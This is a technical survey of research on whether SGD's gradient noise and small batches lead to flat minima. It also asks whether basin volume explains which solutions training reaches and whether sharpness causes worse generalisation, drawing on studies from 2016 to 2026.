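Measurements provide stronger evidence that gradient noise drives training towards flatter minima than for any exact law describing the effect. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines its own measure of sharpness and predicts that it grows in proportion to B/η, the ratio of batch size to learning rate. At a fixed learning rate, a 16-fold increase in batch size raised this measure 185-fold on MNIST and only about 6-fold on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 30 epochs, so larger batches also meant fewer updates.

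A more accurate theory for large learning rates may be possible. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) derives a continuous-time equation that tracks both the loss and the Hessian trace at large, fixed learning rates. The equation applies to a simple model in which each input has its own pair of weights, and it becomes accurate as the number of inputs grows.

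### When noise leads to sharper minima

The drift towards a low trace depends on how the errors are distributed. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that when some of a model's outputs are noisier than others, SGD can drift towards sharper minima instead.

Xu and colleagues study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. The labels come from a fixed linear rule plus noise, which is either redrawn at every step or a permanent part of the data that the network can't fit. They assume that SGD minimises the loss plus the penalty on batch gradients. Under this assumption, as the learning rate η goes to zero, SGD converges to the minimum with the least gradient fluctuation, meaning the smallest average squared gradient of a single example.

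With two layers, d inputs and d outputs, and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the two quantities are:

- Hessian trace: d‖W₂‖² + d‖W₁‖²
- gradient fluctuation: d Σ σᵢ²‖wᵢ‖² + (Σ σᵢ²)‖W₁‖²

Here W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, wᵢ is the row of W₂ that produces output i, and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise in that output. If every σᵢ² equals σ², the fluctuation is σ² times the trace, so minimising one minimises the other. If the variances differ, the two quantities have different minima.

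The table works out their solution for two outputs, when the correct rule is to copy the input.

| Noise in the two outputs (standard deviations) | Hessian trace | Sharpness λmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 146 | 72 |
| 1 and 0.001 | 1,418 | 709 |

The minimum in the first row, with a trace of 8, exists in every case and fits the rule equally well, but SGD leaves it because noise disturbs the weights less elsewhere. Errors in the noisy output disturb all the weights that connect it to the hidden neurons, in proportion to how active those neurons are. SGD can reduce this disturbance by making the neuron that serves the quiet output less active, but it then has to enlarge that neuron's output weight to keep the quiet output correct. The larger weight adds little fluctuation, because the quiet output has only small errors, but it makes the loss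 much sharper.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for networks of any depth, all the minima with the least fluctuation have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the final sharpness does not depend on the starting weights. These minima are the flattest only if the noise is equally strong in all outputs and uncorrelated between them. Otherwise, the trace of the Hessian grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest noise variances, so it has no upper limit.

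The proof concerns the minima of the modified loss, not the path of training, so it does not show that SGD reaches one of them or how long that would take. It also leaves out higher-order effects of the learning rate. At any fixed learning rate, the stability thresholds still limit how sharp the final minimum can be.

In experiments with a three-layer linear network, training converged to the flattest solution when the noise was 10 in both outputs, but sharpness rose when the noise was 10 in one and 0.1 in the other. A formula for the trace gives 258 in the unequal case, compared with a minimum of 12. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training stopped the rise, so it is not the progressive sharpening seen in full-batch training.

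They then tested nonlinear networks:

- Small fully connected, recurrent and Transformer networks learned to imitate a larger network of the same kind from noisy outputs.
- A fully connected network learned to classify MNIST digits from labels with artificial noise.

In all of the tests, more unequal noise gave sharper solutions, although the effect levelled off when the imbalance was very large. Xu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to limited training time. The tests made the noise unequal by reducing it in some outputs, which also lowered the total noise. In a nonlinear network, part of the difference in sharpness could therefore come from a weaker push towards flat minima. The linear model does not have this problem, since its final sharpness depends only on the relative sizes of the noise in its outputs.

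### Small batches and the direction of drift

The model of Xu and colleagues is a counterexample to the general claim that gradient noise favours flat minima. Noise favours minima where the gradients fluctuate less, and whether these are flat depends on the data. In their model, the batch size changes the strength of the penalty on fluctuation but not which minimum has the least fluctuation, so smaller batches should speed up the drift towards either flatter or sharper minima. When the noise is very unequal, a small batch could therefore reach a sharp minimum sooner than a large one.

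Unequal noise is probably common in practice. Xu and colleagues point to language, where some words are much easier to predict than others, and to datasets where some classes are much rarer. But they did not compare batch sizes, so their experiments do not show how often unequal noise reverses the usual trend.

Small batches are still linked to flatter minima by measurement, but drift near the end of training is a doubtful explanation. In the 2016 experiments, most networks classified nearly all their training examples correctly, so their errors were small and left little noise to cause drift. Noise earlier in training could have had more effect, as the experiment of Yang and colleagues suggests. The stability thresholds offer a firmer explanation because they don't depend on barriers between minima or on noise that persists after the network has fitted its data. They also apply regardless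 of the direction in which noise moves the weights, although they only limit sharpness and do not move the weights towards the flattest minimum.

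## How common are flat and sharp minima?

Whether training finds a sharp or a flat minimum may also depend on how common each kind is. Keskar and colleagues asked about the "relative density" of the two kinds in their question (b). That could mean their number, the volume of weight space they occupy, or the chance that training reaches them, and which kind is more common can depend on the measure used.

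### Number, volume and chance

If a flat basin is twice as wide as a sharp one in each of N directions, its volume is 2^N times as large. With N = 1,000, this factor is about 10³⁰¹, so one flat basin would have more volume than 10³⁰⁰ sharp ones combined. In larger networks, a much smaller difference in width is enough. A basin that is 1% wider in each of a million directions has more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

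The argument only works if the basins differ in many directions. If two minima differ only in their steepest direction, a large difference in sharpness can go with a small difference in volume. For example, if one has a λmax 100 times as high as the other, its basin is a tenth as wide in that direction and so has a tenth of the volume.

Minima can be counted only if they are isolated points. But Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that in a linear network with m layers, the same number of inputs and outputs, and no narrower layer in between, the minima form valleys that extend in at least a fraction 1 − 1/m of all dimensions. With ten layers, that is at least 90% of the independent directions at any minimum. The flattest minima have measure zero within the valley, although others may be almost as flat.

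Volume has a different problem because it can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Some pixels are blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the results. To keep the volume finite, Scherlis and Belrose measure each region by the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall inside it.

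We can calculate all these measures on the two-weight surface ½(ab − 1)². The table gives the share of minima with a sharpness above 10, assuming normally distributed starting weights with mean zero, training in infinitesimal steps, and a very low threshold for "low loss".

| Measure | Starting weights with standard deviation 1 | Starting weights with standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the curve ab = 1 | all but a finite part | all but a finite part |
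| Area of low loss around the curve | all but a finite part | all but a finite part |
| The same area, weighted by starting probability | 0.3% | 22% |
| Chance that training ends there | 0.2% | 38% |

The valley narrows in proportion to 1/a as a grows, but its total area is still infinite, like the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … Almost all the minima are therefore sharp, whether measured by length or by area, but training from small random weights almost always reaches a flat one.

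Scherlis and Belrose separate the effect of volume from that of training. For two regions A and B with low training loss,

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)]

Here P is the chance that training ends in the region, V is the region's weighted volume, and D is the average factor by which training has changed the probability density there. In the last column of the table, volume alone gives odds of about 0.28 that a minimum is sharper than 10, and training raises them to about 0.6.

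According to the volume hypothesis, the volume term matters more than the density term, so training mostly finds the kind of solution that takes up the most volume. In the strongest version, the density depends only on the training loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks.

### A model with countable solutions

If each weight can take only two values, the solutions are separate points, so they can be counted. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) studies a single-layer network with N weights, each equal to 1 or −1. The network classifies a pattern of N inputs by the sign of their weighted sum, and it must fit αN random patterns with random labels. The margin κ of a solution is the smallest absolute value, over all the patterns, of the weighted sum divided by √N. A solution with a large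 margin still fits the data after some of its weights flip, so the margin is a kind of flatness.

The number of solutions with a margin of at least κ is roughly exp(Nφ), and φ falls as κ rises, so large-margin solutions are exponentially rare. At α = 0.5, the surroundings of a typical solution depend on its margin as follows.

| Margin κ | Other solutions nearby |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, until a fixed fraction of all the weights has flipped |
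| Up to about 0.03 | A small dense cluster, with a gap around it |
| About 0.03 to 0.04 | A small dense cluster, with fewer solutions just beyond it |
| About 0.04 to 0.418 (the maximum) | A dense region that extends over long distances |

A solution picked at random would almost certainly be isolated. But learning algorithms find the dense regions, even algorithms that were not designed to look for them. This is the reverse of the 2^N argument, because the flat regions are rare by number and by volume (the same thing for two-valued weights), yet training reaches them. The dense regions start to break up at α ≈ 0.73, somewhat before the point where no solutions remain, at α ≈ 0.83.

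The labels in this model are random, so there is no test accuracy to measure. Baldassi and colleagues rely on earlier work with related models for the claim that isolated solutions generalise poorly and wide flat ones generalise almost optimally. Their calculation applies as N goes to infinity and uses the replica method from statistical physics. This method is not rigorous, although mathematicians have since confirmed some of its results. Baldassi and colleagues found similar results for networks with one hidden layer.

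### Estimating the volume of a basin

For networks with continuous weights, researchers estimate volumes by sampling. The usual method comes from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*:

1. Choose a random direction u and move away from the minimum until the loss exceeds a cutoff, such as 0.1.
2. Record the distance r(u).
3. Repeat for many directions and average r(u)ⁿ, where n is the number of weights.
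4. Multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

The estimate is correct on average, but almost every individual estimate is far too low. Because r is raised to the power n, the longest distances dominate the average, and a random sample is very unlikely to include them. For example, an ellipsoid in a million dimensions with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 10 along the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. But in almost any random direction, the distance from its center to its edge is about 1.41, so the estimate is too low by about 350,000 orders of magnitude.

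The chance that the method overestimates a volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k, so it gives a reliable lower bound. But the ratio of two lower bounds can be quite different from the ratio of the true volumes.

The method also counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without crossing the cutoff, so it misses most of a curved valley. One advantage, as Fan and colleagues show, is that it gives the same area at every point along a valley like ab = 1, whereas λmax varies. This is because stretching a and shrinking b by the same factor preserves both areas and straight lines.

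Scherlis and Belrose improved the sampling by choosing flat directions more often and correcting for the resulting bias. For large networks, they identified the flat directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps. They also defined the region differently, as the set of weights that give outputs very close to those of the original network. Their sampler gave higher estimates than plain random directions, and a higher estimate is almost always a better one because large overestimates are so unlikely. Oddly, using the full Hessian hardly helped on a small network, while using only its diagonal helped a lot.

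Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random starting weights would land in the region around the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, with a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits for each of its roughly 31 million weights, more than the 16 or 32 bits computers usually use to store a weight. Either the estimated probability is still much too low, or training has moved the weights far outside the starting distribution, where any region has a tiny probability. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

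### Tests with wrong answers

Researchers who want to compare good minima with bad ones have to create the bad ones. Huang and colleagues did this by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On a simple two-dimensional problem, they found bad minima close to every point they checked along the path of SGD. The networks at these minima fitted the training data almost perfectly but classified less than 53% of the test data correctly, when guessing would get 50%. SGD itself reached 98.5%, so ordinary training avoids these bad minima even though they lie close to its path.

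On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network reached 97.1% test accuracy and one trained with the extra term reached 28.2%, although both classified all the training images correctly. The estimated volumes around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than around bad ones. If the network had about 270,000 weights, like the one Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the good basins would need to be only about 9% wider on average to produce a difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude.

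Scherlis and Belrose got the same result with a network of 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, but only late in training. For about the first 30,000 steps, the network trained on wrong answers usually had the larger volume. Fan and colleagues found that on MNIST, mislabelled examples amounting to about 3% of the training set made the basin noticeably smaller.

A smaller volume in these tests might reflect the number of examples a network fits rather than poor generalisation. The bad networks fit extra examples in addition to the original ones, and fitting more examples probably requires more precise weights, whether or not the labels are correct.

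### Sharp minima from larger datasets

Fan and colleagues separated the two by adding correctly labelled examples. They trained networks on different fractions of a dataset, then measured all the networks' basins on the loss surface of a small fraction. Their estimates used 500 random directions, scaled by filter normalisation, and a loss cutoff of 0.1.

Training on 60 MNIST images led to a minimum with a large basin and a test accuracy of about 67.5%. A network trained on all 60,000 images also fits those 60 and reached 97.7%, but its basin on the 60-image loss surface was much smaller. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10. The small dataset's loss surface therefore has minima that generalise far better, but they are sharp and occupy little volume, which may be why training on the small dataset doesn't find them.

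In general, adding data shrank every basin, and the ones that generalised poorly shrank fastest. Wrongly labelled examples shrank the basins more than the same number of correct ones, which suggests that most sharp minima are bad and a few are very good. Correct examples also reduce the volume, so the confounder is real, but it does not explain the whole difference.

On the image datasets, the largest radius r_max of the basin that training found followed a power law in the number of examples M:

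r_max ∝ M^α

For the main MNIST network, α was −0.18, so going from 60 to 60,000 examples shrinks the basin's radius by a factor of about 3.6. Because the network has about 235,000 weights, the basin's volume shrinks by about 130,000 orders of magnitude. But α depends on how one measures the basin. It was −0.26 with a loss cutoff of 0.01 and −0.09 without filter normalisation.

Two other tasks, a small two-dimensional classification problem and modular arithmetic, did not fit the pattern. In both, networks trained on large datasets sometimes ended up in smaller basins than networks trained on even more data. In the arithmetic task, the basin also kept shrinking during a long training run in which test accuracy stayed low for many epochs and then rose suddenly. The final network was at a sharp minimum but had probably learned a simple rule.

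Fan and colleagues suggest that the smaller basins might be so numerous that their total volume is larger, but they did not measure that total. Without that measurement, the volume hypothesis is hard to refute, because one can always explain a small basin by supposing that there are many others like it.

### Guessing the weights

Random guessing avoids this problem because it finds solutions in proportion to their total volume. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified all the training examples correctly. The networks had more than 10,000 weights and had to distinguish two classes of images, given between 2 and 32 training examples. The guessed networks had about the same test accuracy as networks trained with SGD.

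That result depends on how one makes the comparison. Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks by training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights, and acknowledge in their slides that SGD would otherwise do much better. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the SGD runs as well. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large. Once such a network fits its examples, the loss is already tiny and SGD almost stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, the average test accuracies were:

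- 82.8% for guessing
- 83.6% for SGD with the large starting weights
- 96.3% for SGD with standard starting weights

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. They conclude that good solutions occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data. Wider networks had better test accuracy when trained with SGD but not when found by guessing, and width did not change the chance that a guess would fit the data.

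The architecture still matters. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, so randomly chosen weights that fit the data often generalise. The effect disappeared with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

Guessing takes too many tries when there is more data. If each guess gave random answers, fitting 32 examples would take about 4.3 billion tries on average, and every extra example would double that. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 examples by using networks with two-valued weights and the Wang–Landau algorithm, a counting method from physics. The algorithm estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. It flips a few weights at a time and is more likely to move to combinations with low estimated counts. Each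 visit to a combination raises its estimate. Once the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts.

The table shows results for the smallest network, which had about 76,000 weights. A "typical solution" has the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly.

| Dataset and training examples | Typical solution | Full-batch training | Small-batch training |
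|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across three architectures and both datasets, small-batch training outperformed the typical solution by 17–27 percentage points with 30 examples, but by only 7–12 points with 600. Between 300 and 600 examples, however, the gap grew slightly for three of the six pairs of architecture and dataset. Full-batch training did better than small-batch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so gradient noise does not explain why trained networks outperform typical solutions.

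Other work suggests that the lead can disappear. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that, in a small network on a simple dataset, typical solutions had much higher test accuracy than trained ones. *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2026) found typical solutions that matched or beat SGD's on several tasks with larger datasets, though in one case the effect vanished for wide networks. Pakman and colleagues think dataset size explains their disagreement with Peleg and Hein. Their own results suggest this too, but the lead was still a substantial 7–12 points at 600 examples, the largest dataset they tested.

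### Batch size and realistic networks

Fan and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of MNIST examples, larger batches led to smaller basins and lower test accuracy. But without batch normalisation, a network's loss surface is the same at every batch size, and so are the volumes of its regions. Batch size can therefore change only the density term in Scherlis and Belrose's formula. How common flat minima are may help explain why training finds them, but not why small batches find flatter ones than large batches do.

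Volume also doesn't reliably predict which of two similar networks will have higher test accuracy. Fan and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same data from different starting weights and found that the relationship between volume and test accuracy was noisy and varied with the task and the amount of data.

For networks of practical size, nobody knows what share of the low-loss volume is flat. The Wang–Landau runs took up to 645 hours for about 152,000 two-valued weights and 600 examples. Monte Carlo estimates can handle millions of weights, but they give only a lower bound on the volume of the region around an already trained network, and they don't show how many similar regions exist elsewhere. The experiments that sample the total volume sort solutions by test accuracy rather than sharpness, so they don't directly answer question (b).

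Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given result. The probability of starting in that set would be the chance of reaching that result. This chance is the quantity that matters most for large-batch training, and one could compare it between batch sizes.

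## Do sharp minima explain worse test results?

Steering large-batch training towards flat minima is worthwhile only if flatness, or something that comes with it, improves test results. The 2016 experiments support the claim that the sharper of two trained networks usually does worse on test data, but they don't establish whether sharpness is the cause. Small batches might, for example, lower sharpness and raise accuracy through separate mechanisms. Sharpness would then predict test results, but making a minimum flatter would not in itself raise test accuracy.

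### Rescaling a network

The best-known objection is that networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in sharpness, as they do on the two-weight surface ½(ab − 1)². *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that this also happens in networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying such a neuron's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so the network computes the same function if one layer's weights are multiplied by α and the next layer's weights are divided by α. But this change divides the curvature with respect to the first of these layers by α² and multiplies the curvature with respect to the next one by α².

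Take one ReLU neuron with two input weights and one output weight, and a single training example with inputs 1 and 2 and target 3. The loss is half the squared error.

| α | Input weights | Output weight | Prediction | Sharpness λmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 900 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 100 | 3 | 50,000 |

The sharpness is 5/α² + 9α², which has no upper limit, yet all four networks give the same output for every input. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so counting the steep directions does not avoid the problem. Dinh and colleagues also prove that the low-loss region around every minimum of such a network has infinite volume, so measuring flatness by basin volume makes all minima equally flat.

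The 2016 measure φ also depends on the scale of the weights. Dinh and colleagues made φ high by shrinking a layer until the search box included a network in which that layer is zero and the input has no effect on the output. They could not construct a similar example for the version of φ that searches random slices of weight space, and the large-batch minima were also sharper by that version.

Multiplying one layer's weights and biases in a ReLU network by a constant, and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant, can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs. A high λmax therefore can't by itself cause errors. It could still predict worse test results, because ordinary training may never produce weights scaled so unevenly between layers.

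### Measures that ignore rescaling

One reply is to change the measure. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move only in proportion to its own size. In one common version it is

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ|

where ρ sets the size of the search. Rescaling a weight rescales its permitted range by the same factor, so the same functions stay within reach and the measure does not change. A related version multiplies the Hessian entry for each pair of weights by the sizes of both weights before taking the largest eigenvalue. In the example above, this gives 14 for every α.

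*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. It used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks that sharpness ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A value of 0.30 means sharpness ranks 65% of pairs correctly.

| Networks | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
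|---|---|---|
| 56 vision Transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length and others | Little on ImageNet, negative on altered kinds of image |
| 50 versions of BERT, a language model | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
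| ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and others | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
| Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 | The same | As low as −0.68 |

On one set of unusual test sentences, the BERT networks' error ranged from 45% to 95%, yet sharpness still gave no useful ranking, so a lack of variation does not explain the BERT result. The flattest networks did not reliably do best in any of these settings.

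On CIFAR-10, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and the same use of mixup (training on blends of two images). The correlation broke down only when comparing networks that differed in these settings. Comparisons of batch sizes usually hold such settings fixed, so sharpness has a good chance of predicting accuracy in them.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness mostly tracks the learning rate. Higher rates gave flatter networks whether or not they improved test results. In the CLIP experiments, higher rates probably hurt performance on altered images because large updates damage the robust features that CLIP had learned from a much larger dataset.

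They also give a simple model in which the right measure depends on the data. Each input has an effective weight, which is the product of two trained weights. With a suitable rescaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the effective weights' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value. For example, a solution with effective weights (2, 0, 0, 0) is flatter than one with (1, 1, 1, 1) by the average-case measure (2 against 4), but sharper by the worst-case measure (2 against 1). The average-case measure is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better if all of them do.

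Newer measures have a mixed record. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) measures how unevenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread within a layer. Rescaling a layer multiplies all these eigenvalues by the same number, so it doesn't change the unevenness. The paper reports strong correlations between this measure and the difference between test and training loss on three image datasets. However, the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the plots use the value that gave the highest correlation. The measure also ignores overall curvature, so a layer whose eigenvalues are all 1,000 counts as flat.

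*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* uses a measure of sharpness that stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that preserves the network's function. The measure predicted generalisation across batch sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but was inconsistently related to it across learning rates on CIFAR-10. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that ordinary sharpness was an unreliable predictor of generalisation for the language model GPT-2. With the AdamW optimiser, sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps between training and test loss.

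### Lowering sharpness without raising accuracy

Correlations can't show how making a minimum flatter would affect test accuracy. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton changed λmax in several ways and checked whether test accuracy changed with it. Their main experiments trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, using a small batch of 100 examples and a large batch of 5,000. Every run continued until training accuracy reached 99%.

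| Change | λmax | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Stronger SAM penalty | Falls | Rises | Flat or slightly lower |
| Batch size and learning rate raised together | Falls | About the same | Not tested |
| Heavy dropout | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation at a high learning rate | Little change | Rises | Rises |

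With the large batch, λmax stayed close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a tenfold increase in the learning rate made the minimum about ten times flatter. Beyond a certain point, the extra flatness did not improve accuracy. Across runs with batches of 200, 500 and 50,000, the benefit of a high learning rate gradually shrank as the batch grew, and sometimes reversed.

Some small-batch and large-batch networks ended with about the same sharpness (λmax), but the small-batch ones were still much more accurate. This is the most direct evidence against λmax as the explanation of the generalisation gap.

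*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM, which aims to reduce sharpness by updating the weights with the gradient from a nearby point of higher loss. When Kaur and colleagues ran SAM at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05, a stronger penalty lowered λmax for both batch sizes at each rate but raised accuracy only for the small batch. A 32-layer residual network without batch normalisation showed the same pattern with batches of 100 and 1,000.

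The third experiment kept the ratio of batch size to learning rate fixed. At a ratio of 20,000, for example, batches of 100, 200 and 500 had learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025. Test accuracy was similar for all three, but the largest batch gave the flattest minimum because its learning rate was higher. Accuracy varied with the ratio, which also sets the strength of the gradient noise, so the noise may affect accuracy in a way that λmax does not measure.

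The dropout experiment, which switched off random neurons during training, used a network with two hidden layers and the Fashion-MNIST dataset. As the share of dropped neurons rose, accuracy improved up to about 20% and then declined, while λmax kept falling. This is weaker evidence, because heavy dropout also makes it harder to learn anything complicated, which could outweigh a benefit from flatness. Hidden side effects could have cancelled such a benefit in the other experiments too, but it would be a coincidence for this to happen with both SAM and the learning rate, and only at large batch sizes.

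Batch normalisation left λmax almost unchanged at most learning rates, but lowered accuracy at low learning rates and raised it at high ones. In an important exception to the main result, higher learning rates and SAM improved the accuracy of VGG-11 with batch normalisation at a batch size of 5,000, although the SAM result comes from one run per setting. The 2016 networks also had batch normalisation, so methods that reduce sharpness might have helped them.

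Kaur and colleagues conclude that λmax does not explain improvements in generalisation. They note that this conclusion may not apply to other measures, such as the Hessian trace.

### Flattest solutions that fail

The trace also has counterexamples. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks on an artificial task where each input is a list of 1s and −1s and the correct answer is the product of the first two entries. They used lists of 30 entries, 100 training examples, and SAM with a batch size of one, which theory links to a low trace.

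| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The positive theorem for networks without bias terms (constants added to the neurons' inputs) requires somewhat more training examples than each input has entries. The positive theorem for networks with batch normalisation requires a training set with a special structure, but networks trained with SAM generalised even when the training set lacked that structure.

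With bias terms, a network can memorise the training set by giving each example its own neuron, which outputs zero for every other input. There are about a billion possible inputs, so a network that has memorised 100 of them fails on almost all the rest. Another network uses four neurons, one for each combination of the first two entries, and is correct on every input. Wen and colleagues prove that both networks reach the lowest possible trace, which is 4√31, or about 22.3, for inputs of this length. The trace therefore can't distinguish a network that has learned the rule from one that has only memorised its examples.

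In practice, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test accuracy was much worse and started to fall further after 4,000 epochs. Reducing sharpness can therefore lower test accuracy. Flat memorising solutions also exist in the networks with layer normalisation (which rescales the hidden neurons' outputs for each example), but SAM did not end up at one. Something other than low sharpness must have led it to a good solution.

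These results disprove the general claim that flatness causes good generalisation, but they do not show how often the claim fails in ordinary networks. A method that lowers sharpness may still improve test results in those networks.

### The evidence from large correlation studies

The main evidence that sharpness predicts test results comes from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven training settings and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with all 2,187 combinations, stopping each run at the same low loss. They then checked how well each of more than 40 measures ranked the networks by the difference between test and training error. Measures related to sharpness did best overall.

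The table gives rank correlations for two of these measures. Both measure the largest worst-case change to the weights that keeps training error at or below 10%, and the relative version scales the change to the size of each weight. The last column ranks networks by the setting itself, in the order experience suggests.

| Setting varied | Sharpness | Relative sharpness | The setting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
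| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| All seven together | 0.40 | 0.48 | n/a |

Sharpness predicts the effect of batch size here, but less well than batch size itself does. This would be expected if batch size affected sharpness and generalisation separately. Jiang and colleagues warn about this possibility and tried to reduce it by measuring what sharpness adds once any two of the settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, relative sharpness scored 0.054, compared with about 0.0001 for random guessing and at most 0.036 for the measures they highlight that use the size of the weights. This is modest evidence that sharpness contains information of its own, but it falls well short of showing that sharpness causes worse generalisation.

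Averages can also hide a measure's failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 similar measures in 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

There is also a theoretical argument for flatness. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the test error of a network whose weights have random noise added to them. One first chooses a distribution P over the weights without looking at the data. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, a standard form of the bound is

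test error ≤ training error + √[(KL + log(2√n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q, n is the number of training examples, and KL measures how far Q is from P. If P and Q are Gaussians with standard deviation s in every direction and centres a distance D apart, then KL = D²/(2s²). At a flat minimum, more noise can be added before the training error rises, so s can be larger and KL smaller.

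Suppose n = 50,000 and D = 10. If the network tolerates noise of s = 0.01, KL is 500,000 and the square root is about 2.2, which makes the bound useless because the error rate can't exceed 1. If it tolerates s = 0.1, KL is 5,000 and the test error can exceed the training error by at most about 0.22. Tolerating ten times as much noise for the same rise in loss requires a Hessian trace 100 times lower.

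The bound depends on the size of the weights as well as on sharpness, which partly answers the rescaling objection. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that rescaling often lowers one and raises the other. In a layer with batch normalisation, for instance, halving the weights quadruples the curvature but divides their squared size by four. However, rescaling can also raise both. In the ReLU example, reducing α from 1 to 0.1 raises the sharpness from 14 to 500 and the squared size of the weights from 3 to 100, so the bound gets looser even though the function stays the same.

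These bounds support the claim that a network can't do much worse on test data than on training data if it is flat enough and its weights are close enough to the centre of P. They don't imply that a sharp network will do badly, and according to Jiang and colleagues, almost all of them are too loose to be informative about real networks.

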